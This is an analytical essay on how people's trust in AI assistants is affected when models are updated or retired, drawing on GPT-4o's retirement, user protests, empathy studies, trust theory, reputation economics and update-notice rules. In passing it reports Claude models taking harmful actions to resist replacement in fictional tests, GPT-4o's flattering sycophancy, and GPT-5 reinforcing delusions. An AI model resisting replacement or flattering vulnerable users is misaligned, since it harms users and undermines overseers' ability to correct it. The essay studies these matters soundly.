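| May 13, 2024 | OpenAI released GPT-4o, which became ChatGPT's default model |
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 became the default, and most ChatGPT users lost access to GPT-4o |
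| Days later | OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers |
| September 2025 | OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models during sensitive conversations, whichever model the user had selected |
| February 13, 2026 | OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| February 17, 2026 | OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest, the name for the version used in ChatGPT, from the API |
| October 23, 2026 | Shutdown date for the first dated version in the API, from May 2024 |
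| January 14, 2027 | Planned shutdown of the two remaining dated versions in the API |

The October shutdown, which OpenAI's *Deprecations* had scheduled for the 23rd, seems to have gone ahead. Four days after that date, Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) reported that OpenAI had switched off the models due to end then, and the models it listed included some versions of GPT-4o. By November, OpenAI no longer listed the May 2024 version among its upcoming shutdowns. The two remaining versions got three months' notice, half of what OpenAI promises for generally available models, as Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out.

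When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI αποσύρει το GPT-4o εν μέσω νομικών και κοινωνικών πιέσεων*, a Greek report based on TechCrunch's coverage, put this at about 800,000 people. This estimate is rough because it applies a daily share to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. The low share is weak evidence of how many people preferred GPT-4o, since only subscribers could select it.

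The model behind the name GPT-4o had also changed while people were using it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) notes that OpenAI updated the version in ChatGPT in March 2025 but never gave developers a dated copy of the update. The newest dated copy was from November 2024. After February 17, 2026, a user who moved to the API to keep talking to GPT-4o would therefore have got an older version than the one she had known in ChatGPT the previous summer. She might still have been delighted with it, but her experience that summer was, strictly speaking, with a different version.

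Some users were still campaigning to save GPT-4o in October 2026. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a proposal by a campaigner called BlueBeba that OpenAI publish the model's weights as an archive. He asked only for the finished model, not the training data or methods, and compared this to asking for a cooked dish without the recipe. With the weights, people could run the same model for as long as they had the computers to do it. They would still need suitable instructions and their saved conversations to get back much of what they had in ChatGPT.

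### What the protesters said they had lost

Protesters in August 2025 used the hashtag #keep4o. Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts that used it on X between August 6 and 14, and two researchers coded all of them. In about 27% of the posts, people expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and in about 13% they described depending on it for work or other tasks. Of the 501 posts in either group, about six in ten were only about the relationship, two in ten were only about practical dependence, and the rest were about both.

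The practical complaints come closer to trust built through acquaintance. These users had learned GPT-4o's quirks, worked out how to phrase requests, and organised their work around the kind of answer it gave. One called it "my partner in my creative business". If a novelist has spent a year learning which scenes a model drafts well and which she must write herself, even a replacement that scores higher on every benchmark makes some of that knowledge useless. She had good reason to rely on the old model for the scenes it drafted well, and she doesn't yet have the same reason to rely on the new one.

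Developers with no evident attachment to a model make similar complaints. One poster on OpenAI's community forum asks the company to keep GPT-4.1 until there is a "genuine behavioral replacement". Another worries that losing an image model could spoil the visual identity of a game. These people want the output to stay the same, for reasons that have little to do with warmth.

The relational posts are harder to interpret. A student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend", which vividly describes a felt loss but not what the earlier model did well. Others said more specifically that GPT-5 was less creative, ignored their emotions or deflected blame. A researcher could at least try to test each of these claims.

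Many posts objected to the way OpenAI had made the change. Lai concludes that the forced removal of choice was a key catalyst in turning private grievances into a protest about users' rights. The evidence is an association between wording about lost choice and wording about rights, and Lai warns that the study's design can't establish a cause. Someone who writes that OpenAI took away her choice is quite likely to write that she has a right to choose, whatever first upset her. A user could also object to how OpenAI made the change even if she thought GPT-5 was the better model.

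The sample is also narrow. The posts came from 381 accounts, or about four posts each, and anyone who used the hashtag was likely to want GPT-4o back. Users who liked GPT-5 had little reason to join the campaign, and Heidelberg University's *Your 5 is Not My 4o*, a small ethnographic study of posts on X, Reddit and the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, found that a large proportion of users praised GPT-5 as more professional and capable.

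Wu followed the movement for longer, collecting 61,846 original posts in several languages from August 2025 to March 2026, and used GPT-4o mini to sort them by theme, reason and demand. Users wanted to keep GPT-4o partly because they had built up value through long use and found its replacements inadequate. They also demanded changes to how OpenAI manages and retires models. Wu concludes that a technical successor doesn't necessarily replace the old model effectively for the people who used it. The study supports this as an account of what campaigners thought, but its sample has the same bias as Lai's, and collecting more posts from a self-selected group doesn't make the group more typical.

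### Had the new models lost empathy?

Keeman and Keeman tested the most common complaint about GPT-4o's successors, that they had lost their empathy. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 conversations in which a user faces difficulties such as grief, panic attacks or loneliness. The researchers sent each conversation's ten messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, five times per model, and collected 2,100 replies. An automated system scored every reply from 1 to 10 on six measures. The table shows the averages for three of them.

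| Measure | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Safety of advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The newer models scored slightly higher for empathy, but the differences were small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.115). The scores for recognising a crisis and giving safe advice did change. In a conversation with a 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis dropped to 3.6 early on, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But when the user described panic attacks, GPT-4o scored 9.68 for the safety of its advice and GPT-5-mini only 7.64. The scoring penalised advice that a model should have left to a professional, so a lower score didn't always mean the advice was wrong.

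This difference in conduct is real and would matter to the carer. Keeman and Keeman report that when a user asked whether to stop taking medication, GPT-4o consistently told them to talk to a doctor. A successor more willing to answer such questions directly could mislead someone who had come to expect to be referred to a doctor.

However, the test is weak evidence that empathy stayed the same. All three models scored near the top of the scale, which left little room for differences to appear. The instructions told every model to "be warm", which may have removed the difference in default manner that users had noticed. The comparison also used GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5, and it reached GPT-4o through the API, where the dated versions differed from the later one in ChatGPT. Michael Keeman founded the company that makes the scoring system, and no human experts had checked its scores.

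Keeman and Keeman suggest why users might have felt a loss of empathy when it hadn't declined. GPT-4o's replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's, and people tend to judge an experience by its most intense moments, so a user might remember one unusually perceptive reply and forget the ordinary ones. But GPT-4o's empathy scores varied only slightly more than GPT-5-mini's, with standard deviations of 0.73 and 0.63, and o4-mini's varied more than either. They answer that few people chatted with o4-mini, so its best moments went unseen. They may be right, but their experiment had no human participants, so it can't show what anyone remembered.

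Their stronger point is that users can't easily tell when a model has missed a crisis. Someone who hints at suicide and receives a soothing reply may feel understood, and may be in no state to notice that the reply ignored the danger. That person would then still think well of the model after one of its worst failures.

### Noticing a change without being told

Users in these episodes mostly knew something had changed. The Replika update removed an obvious feature, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 with a launch event at which GPT-4o wrote its own eulogy. People who have heard that their assistant is gone will look for differences, and some of the differences they find may be due to chance. Complaints after an announcement therefore don't show how well people can detect a change.

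When a change is unannounced, users have to guess whether it happened. After ChatGPT began to switch models during sensitive conversations, a subscriber who had selected GPT-4o could receive a reply from GPT-5. Wu observes that users of such services usually can't see the settings that produce an answer, so they have to infer a change from the answers. A subscriber who wrote about her divorce and found the reply strangely formal might have correctly noticed a switch, or she might have seen ordinary variation in GPT-4o's replies.

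A blind test would show whether a user can tell two versions apart. A tester could show her ten pairs of answers to questions like her own, one from each version, and ask her to pick the old version's answer in each pair. If she were guessing, she would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time (11/1024). To find out whether she recognised the old version's judgement or only its style, the tester could have an editor rewrite all the answers in the same tone and repeat the test. If her score then fell to about five out of ten, she had recognised little beyond the style. None of the studies of Replika or GPT-4o ran such a test.

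Even when someone notices a change in manner, it is only weak evidence of a change in judgement. Suppose that one update in five alters how an assistant judges medical questions. Suppose also that users notice a new tone in 80% of those updates, and in 60% of the updates that leave its judgement alone. If the carer notices a new tone, the probability that its judgement has changed is

(0.2 × 0.8)/(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.25,

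up from 0.20. If she notices nothing, it falls to about 0.11. The figures are invented, but her impression would be much more informative only if changes in tone and in judgement nearly always came together. On these figures, if she checked the assistant only when it sounded different, she would miss one in five of the updates that mattered.

Noticing mistakes doesn't protect people at once either, as the workers in Bansal and colleagues' sorting game found when an update introduced new errors.

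### A real loss, or a manner that pleased

There are two ways to understand the protest over GPT-4o. One is that people had learned what the model was like through long use and correctly noticed that its replacement was different. The other is that they missed a manner that flattered them and sometimes did harm.

Solid evidence supports the first reading when it comes to manner. OpenAI designed GPT-5 to be less sycophantic and later acknowledged that some users preferred GPT-4o's conversational style, so the users who found the new tone colder had noticed a real change. Users who had built their work around GPT-4o also lost something that didn't depend on flattery. A model's manner is part of what makes it useful to a novelist, and she is well placed to say whether its replacement writes worse dialogue.

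The evidence for the second reading is strongest where users were vulnerable. Liberal.gr reports that lawsuits blamed GPT-4o for self-harm and delusions, and that the model still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company retired it from ChatGPT. The lawsuits are allegations, and a high score doesn't show that any particular user was harmed. But together with the missed crises in Keeman and Keeman's test, the lawsuits and the score suggest that some people felt safest with the model when it was failing them.

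The replacement wasn't necessarily safe. In the tests that Kirgis and colleagues compared, GPT-5 reinforced delusions far more often than it resisted them in August 2025, the month of the first protest. A user who distrusted GPT-5 then could have been right to do so, even if her only reason was that it was less friendly.

Both readings can also be true of the same person. Suppose a man used GPT-4o to edit his short stories and to talk about his drinking. He may have had excellent reason to trust its edits, because he could judge them himself and editors later accepted the stories. He had far less reason to trust its reassurance that he drank no more than most people. When he lost access to the model, he might well have described both losses in the same words. A researcher coding his post could record that he was attached to GPT-4o and depended on it, but would need his conversations, and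 some knowledge of how he was doing, to tell which part of his trust was warranted.

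## Trusting the company that makes the changes

The carer's assistant has probably run on several models in a year, but one company chose, tested and released all of them. The company can keep a promise for years and compensate people for harm, which no single version can do. Perhaps the carer should think of herself as having dealt with the company all along, as a long-standing patient may trust a surgery rather than any one of its doctors.

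### Persons, systems and companies

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann, in *Trust and Power*, gave separate chapters to personal trust and system trust. Morgner (2013), in *Trust and Confidence*, explains how the two differ. Personal trust grows in steps. One person takes a small risk, the other responds well, and either can withdraw if something goes wrong. System trust is trust in things such as money and the law, and it grows because they keep working. Someone who accepts a ten-pound note has rarely formed an opinion of the people who run the central bank. System trust forms quickly and survives individual disappointments, but people find it hard to say what would justify giving it up.

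Morgner separates the two groups by whether people can address their members. People can write to a person or an organisation but not to the economy, so by this test the provider belongs with the neighbour rather than with money. But the carer has never dealt with the company as she deals with the neighbour. When she took small risks in the first weeks and checked answers against the nurse's advice, she was testing the assistant. To test the company in the same way, she would have had to complain about something and see what it did.

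Luhmann's later essay *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust* (2000) separated confidence from trust. People have confidence when they don't consider any alternative, as when they leave the house each morning without a weapon. They trust when they choose a risk they could have avoided, as parents do when they hire a babysitter. Luhmann added that trust is needed only if the possible damage is greater than the advantage sought. The late dose fits this description, because acting on the assistant's answer saves the carer a wait for the pharmacist but could cause a bleed.

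By this distinction, a silent update leaves the carer with confidence in the new version but not trust, because she doesn't know she has a decision to make. If the company tells her about the change, she can check the answers again, keep the old version if that is possible, or go elsewhere. Continuing as before then becomes her choice, and one she may regret, so telling her also gives her some of the responsibility. This is fair only if she has a reasonable alternative, and refusing the new version is a poor one if it means losing a year of stored notes.

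Luhmann also observed that people who think badly of bureaucracies and large corporations often report good experiences with their own bank or doctor. Both opinions can be correct, since an excellent doctor may work in a badly run health service. In the same way, the carer can't infer much about the company from the quality of her assistant's answers alone.

### The representative who answers

People rarely understand the institutions they depend on, and they often judge them by the staff they meet. In *The Consequences of Modernity* (1990), the sociologist Anthony Giddens calls these meetings "access points". Airline passengers can't inspect the engines, but they can see the cabin crew, and Giddens thinks the crew's casual cheerfulness may reassure them as much as any safety statistics. He contrasts "facework commitments", which people sustain in each other's presence, with the "faceless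 commitments" they make to a body of expertise.

On Giddens's account, everyone knows that they are really trusting the system, whoever represents it. But people can come to trust a doctor, dentist or travel agent they have seen for years almost as they would a friend. A bad experience with a representative can also drive people away from the system. An investor who loses money on a stockbroker's advice, for example, may give up shares altogether.

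The assistant is the carer's access point to the company, since she has probably never spoken to anyone who works there. But it is a worse guide than a cabin crew to whether the system behind it is reliable. The crew fly on the same plane as the passengers and would refuse to board if they saw smoke from an engine. The assistant shares none of the carer's risks and may have no information about a fault the company has found. Giddens also thinks that meeting staff reminds people that the system is run by fallible people, and a fluent answer on a screen doesn't. Since the company can adjust the assistant's manner separately from its medical judgement, a calm tone after an update is even weaker evidence of reliability than a steward's smile.

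Giddens points out that professionals keep much of their work out of sight, partly because patients would trust medical staff less if they knew how many mistakes happened on the wards. An AI company likewise shows users the finished assistant and few of the tests it failed during development. If reading those test results would make the carer stop trusting the company, her trust depends on not having seen them.

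### When the doctor retires

Suppose the family doctor retires after twenty years and sells her practice to a younger man. She can hand over the building, the notes, the telephone number and any unfinished business, such as blood tests she has ordered but not yet seen. The receptionist stays, and may warn him that the carer's father plays down his pain. But the patients knew her judgment and don't yet know his, so he has to earn that part of their trust himself.

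The old doctor can help by introducing the new one. Her patients have good reason to trust her recommendation if he has worked beside her for six months and she has watched him treat them, including a confused old man on a difficult evening, but little reason if she met him through a broker last week. They can then judge him for themselves, perhaps by bringing him minor complaints at first and noticing whether he admits it when he isn't sure, before they rely on him for something serious.

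An AI update usually leaves out these stages. The old version has no experience with its successor and makes no recommendation. The company introduces the new version, often by publishing average test scores. A user who doesn't know to start with something less important may ask the new version about a blood thinner on the first morning.

A company could provide something closer to the six months of working side by side. It could put the same questions to the old and new versions, as the compatibility score of Bansal and colleagues requires, and publish the subjects where their answers differ. It could also keep both versions available for a few months so that users could compare them on their own questions. The carer could then see whether the new version advised her to ring the doctor on the evenings when the old one did.

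A doctor who is selling her practice will get a better price if the patients stay, so she has a reason to praise her successor when she introduces him, whether or not he is any good. The company has a similar reason to praise its new model.

### Names that outlive their owners

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) describes an economic model in which a firm's only asset is its name, which sums up its past record. Owners can sell their names without customers seeing the sale. Customers therefore expect good service from whoever holds a good name, which makes the name worth buying.

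Being able to sell a business's name can keep its owner honest until she leaves. In the game with the neighbour, he neglected the carer's father on the last Thursday because there were no later Thursdays for this to affect. A doctor in her final year has a similar reason to cut corners, unless doing so would lower the price a buyer will pay for her practice. Suppose she could save £20,000 by cutting corners, but the practice would lose £50,000 of its price if word got round. She does better by staying careful as long as the chance of word getting round is above 40%. *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) develops this idea. In its model, each owner works for only a short time, but the name can last indefinitely, so old owners have as much reason as young ones to look after it.

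However, the same market doesn't ensure that good names go to good owners. Tadelis found no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names, where an equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour that nobody could gain by departing from alone. Roughly, if only good doctors bought practices with good names, patients would treat such a name as proof of a good doctor, and bad doctors would then have a strong reason to buy one.

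*Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) shows, more troublingly, that an excellent reputation can attract the kind of owner customers least want. In its model, competent firms can choose high or low effort, while inept firms can only make low effort. Customers see unreliable signs of a firm's effort. When a firm leaves the market, both kinds compete to buy its reputation. Competent firms are most likely to buy an average reputation, which they can improve. Inept firms do better by buying either a poor reputation or an excellent one, which they then use up.

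A name still carries some information in these models. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, finds that reputations rise after a success and fall after a failure even though customers never see the names change hands. But researchers disagree about whether trade in names benefits customers overall. Filipovich (2000) examined several model economies with poorly informed buyers and concluded that such trade didn't improve outcomes and could make them worse. Marvel and Ye (2008), in *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation*, present a model in which better sellers are more likely to be able to sell their trademark when they retire, but may earn less from their reputation while working.

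An AI assistant's name covers a series of models, much as a medical practice's name covers a series of doctors, and users often can't see when one model replaces another. One difference that favours the carer is that the company replacing the model usually keeps the name, so it can't take the money and leave somebody else with the damaged reputation. But it could still use up a good name, for example by putting a cheaper model behind it and relying on the old model's reputation until users noticed.

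She can therefore rely on the company's good name much more for failures that people will notice than for those they may miss. If an assistant stops answering or gets simple sums wrong, millions of people will complain within hours and the company will lose business. But if it gives slightly worse advice about late doses, few people will ask about them, and a family whose father bleeds three weeks later may never connect the bleeding to the advice.

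### How well the carer knows the company

An obvious objection to the whole proposal is that the carer isn't acquainted with the company at all. She has, however, lived through some of its updates. Suppose that it replaced the model four times during the year, and that as far as she could tell her advice never got worse. She may have checked 200 answers, but she has seen only four updates. By the rule that she used for the old version's answers, her estimate that the next update will also be harmless is

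(4 + 1)/(4 + 2) ≈ 0.83.

She would need 18 harmless updates to raise the estimate to 0.95, which would take four and a half years at the same pace.

This is still useful, because her earlier calculation assumed a probability of 0.8 that the relevant dispositions had carried over. She could, at least in principle, check that figure against the company's record with earlier updates, which she could not do using the old version's answers. But establishing such a record takes far more than one person's experience, so she would have to consult independent testers and other users, and would then be relying mainly on the company's reputation.

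The calculation also treats the company as fixed. Its managers may leave, its investors may want profits sooner, and the people who delayed last year's release to repair a fault may not be there for the next one. A company keeps its name through such changes too, so the problem the economists describe can arise inside a single firm.

A second objection is that the company's interests may differ most sharply from the carer's when it decides what to change. It might shorten the model's reasoning to save money, or make the model more agreeable because agreeable models keep subscribers. Doctors face similar temptations. Giddens mentions codes of professional ethics, sometimes backed by legal penalties, as one way experts keep each other trustworthy. The carer can count on a similar check on an AI company only to the extent that outsiders have the power to inspect what it does.

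Finally, the company can change how the assistant behaves without telling her. Chishti and colleagues point out that providers describe general improvements in their release notes but seldom disclose which tasks a new version performs worse on. They add that an outsider who notices a different answer can't tell whether it came from new weights, a new safety policy, a change in the infrastructure that runs the model, or chance.

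Most patients would leave a medical practice that hid its doctors behind a screen and kept swapping them. If an inspector had checked the practice's results, patients might still have good statistical reasons to rely on its advice. But they wouldn't know which doctor was advising them, so they couldn't use their own experience to decide when to be careful.

### Updates that users can't make sense of

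Telling users that something has changed may not be enough. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) examines cases in which even expert users can't explain why a system now gives a different output for the same input. According to the paper, this can happen because the company kept no usable record of what it changed, because it buried the record in technical documents, or because it gave users an accurate explanation that they have neither the time nor the training to follow.

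Ferrario and Hatherley reject the simplest remedies. If a company announced every change, users would stop reading the announcements. If it announced none, users would keep relying on what they had learned about an older version. Stopping all updates would let the system fall behind changes in the world, such as new equipment in a hospital.

The main example is a system that helps emergency doctors deal with strokes. It reads brain scans and clinical details, then recommends treating the patient on the spot, transferring him to a specialist centre, or monitoring him. The doctors have only minutes to decide, so they depend on what they have learned about the system over eight months. Then new software in the hospital network's scanners alters the images slightly, and the company retrains the model on recent cases. Its overall performance improves a little, but it now recommends transfer more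 often for some elderly patients with moderate strokes, and its advice on borderline cases changes more often. The system still meets every condition of its approval, yet some of what the doctors have learned about it is wrong.

Under their proposal, the company would first choose several measurable qualities, such as accuracy and robustness, and use the measurements to place the system on one of a few levels. A drop to a lower level would trigger a serious response, such as withdrawing the update or assessing the system again. The new part of the proposal covers updates that leave the level unchanged. Let **m**(*t*₀) be the measurements when the system came into use and **m**(*t*ᵢ) the measurements after a later update. The company must tell users about the update if

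Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*t*ᵢ)) > ε,

where Δ measures how far apart the two sets of measurements are and ε is a threshold chosen for the setting.

The simplest version of Δ adds up the absolute differences. Suppose the update raises the system's overall accuracy from 94% to 95% but lowers its accuracy for patients over 75 from 93% to 88%. The differences are one point and five points, so Δ is 6. If the threshold is 4, the company has to tell the doctors. If it had measured only overall accuracy, Δ would be 1 and the company would not have to tell them. The rule protects users only if someone has already chosen to measure the cases they care about. Ferrario and Hatherley leave the choice of what to measure to be justified for each system.

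The rule also has a flaw, because it always compares the system with its starting point. Suppose the company withdraws the update after two months and restores the original model. The measurements return to their original values, so Δ is 0 and the rule requires no notice. But by then the doctors have learned to be wary of the system's advice about elderly patients, and they will stay wary without good reason. Comparing each update with the last version that users heard about would solve this problem.

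Ferrario and Hatherley want notices to appear where people make their decisions. For the stroke system, they suggest a short banner with the date of the update and a warning that recommendations to transfer patients over 75 may differ from earlier ones. A doctor could tap it to see a comparison. Managers would get a fuller summary, and auditors would get the complete record. Recipients would confirm that they had seen the notice.

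They explain the value of this confirmation with an imagined inquiry. Four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it follows the system's advice to monitor a patient, who then gets much worse. The company can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. If the company had sent a notice and she had confirmed it, the inquiry could establish who knew about the change.

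But this could also shift the blame to the person with the least power to prevent the harm. A tired doctor who taps "confirm" may have shown only that the banner appeared on her screen. Ferrario and Hatherley treat decisions made after a confirmed notice as properly informed. That depends on whether doctors understand the notices, a question Ferrario and Hatherley leave to future research.

A similar notice would help the carer. If the company told her that answers about missed medicines might have changed since 3 June, she would know which expectations to check. This would help her more than an announcement that the new model was more intelligent. A company with a billion users can't write a notice for each of them, but it could publish a list of affected subjects.

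### What companies and regulators do now

Each measure that companies and regulators have adopted supports only some of the grounds for trust. Some produce evidence about how a system will behave, and others commit someone to a course of action. A few preserve a memory of earlier dealings or make it easier to hold someone accountable for failures.

Anthropic has promised to keep old models' weights and to interview each model when it retires. Staff ask the model about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and keep the transcripts with a report. The company has not promised to act on those preferences. One reason for the interviews is that in fictional tests, some Claude models that faced replacement took harmful actions when they had no other way to object. Another is that Anthropic thinks it's possible that models have experiences that matter morally.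 In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was mostly neutral about its retirement, but it asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who valued a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a procedure and published a trial page of advice for those users.

The company can keep these commitments, but it gives users no way to enforce them. The stored weights could also help with accountability. If the carer's father bled after a late dose, investigators could put her question to the old version again, provided the company had also kept that version's instructions and filters. But neither the stored weights nor the retirement interview gives her any evidence about the successor or preserves the assistant's memory of her. The old doctor's introduction was useful because she had watched the new doctor work, whereas a retirement interview is about the model being retired.

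Anthropic went further with Claude Opus 3. Paying subscribers keep access to the model, and according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, developers can request access, which staff intend to grant liberally. Someone who has spent a year learning how Opus 3 makes judgments can therefore keep using that knowledge, as long as the instructions and filters around the model stay much the same. But the company hasn't committed to a minimum period of access.

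In its retirement interview, Opus 3 expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so the company gave it a newsletter, with a weekly essay for at least three months. Staff review the essays but don't edit them. The essays may please readers who are attached to the model, but they are poor evidence of how it would answer a question about medicine.

Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because it was interesting to study and partly because many people loved it. At release, it was also the company's best-aligned model, meaning its behavior best matched what its developers intended. Affection is an understandable reason to keep a model, but the protests over GPT-4o showed that people can be strongly attached to a model that served some of them badly. A company that wanted to preserve warranted trust would also have to ask which models people had good reason to rely on, which might include dull models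 that nobody would campaign to keep.

OpenAI's advance notices support commitment modestly, by letting users know how long they can count on a model. They also give people time to gather evidence: with three months' warning, the carer could put her ten test questions to both versions before the old one disappeared. But she can't learn from a retirement date how the replacement will behave, and for the last versions of GPT-4o, OpenAI gave less notice than it promises. Its release notes help more with accountability. The note about GPT-5.2 Thinking's shortened reasoning came too late to warn users, but it did give them an explanation.

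A provider might also shelve a new model because of the results of its own safety tests. A company that holds back a product usually gives up income, so the decision is better evidence of its priorities than a launch is, just as a large sacrifice by a friend is better evidence of care than a routine favour. But if the public can't examine the tests, nobody outside the company can rule out commercial or legal reasons. The company also wouldn't be committed to doing the same next time, and the carer would know no more about the model that answers her tonight.

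Regulators of medical AI have tried to settle some of these questions before an update happens. Ferrario and Hatherley, drawing on a 2021 account, describe the US Food and Drug Administration's approach, which centres on a "Predetermined Change Control Plan". The maker of a device specifies in advance which kinds of change it expects to make, how it will make them, and how it will check that the device remains safe and effective. The maker also monitors how the device performs in real use. A plan for the stroke system might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as it still detected a stated share of major blockages.

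The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems that keep learning. A change that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment doesn't require a new one, but a change to the system's intended purpose does, as does an unplanned change that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements.

Such plans support commitment better than the companies' voluntary promises, because the maker accepts limits before it knows which changes will be profitable, and a regulator can hold it to them. They also require evidence from tests of each change. But they don't preserve what individual users have learned. The update to the stroke system could have fully followed an approved plan and still misled the doctors about elderly patients, which is why Ferrario and Hatherley want a separate rule for telling users about updates. Such a plan may not help the carer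 either, because these rules concern software with a medical purpose, and the general assistant she asks about blood thinners may fall outside them.
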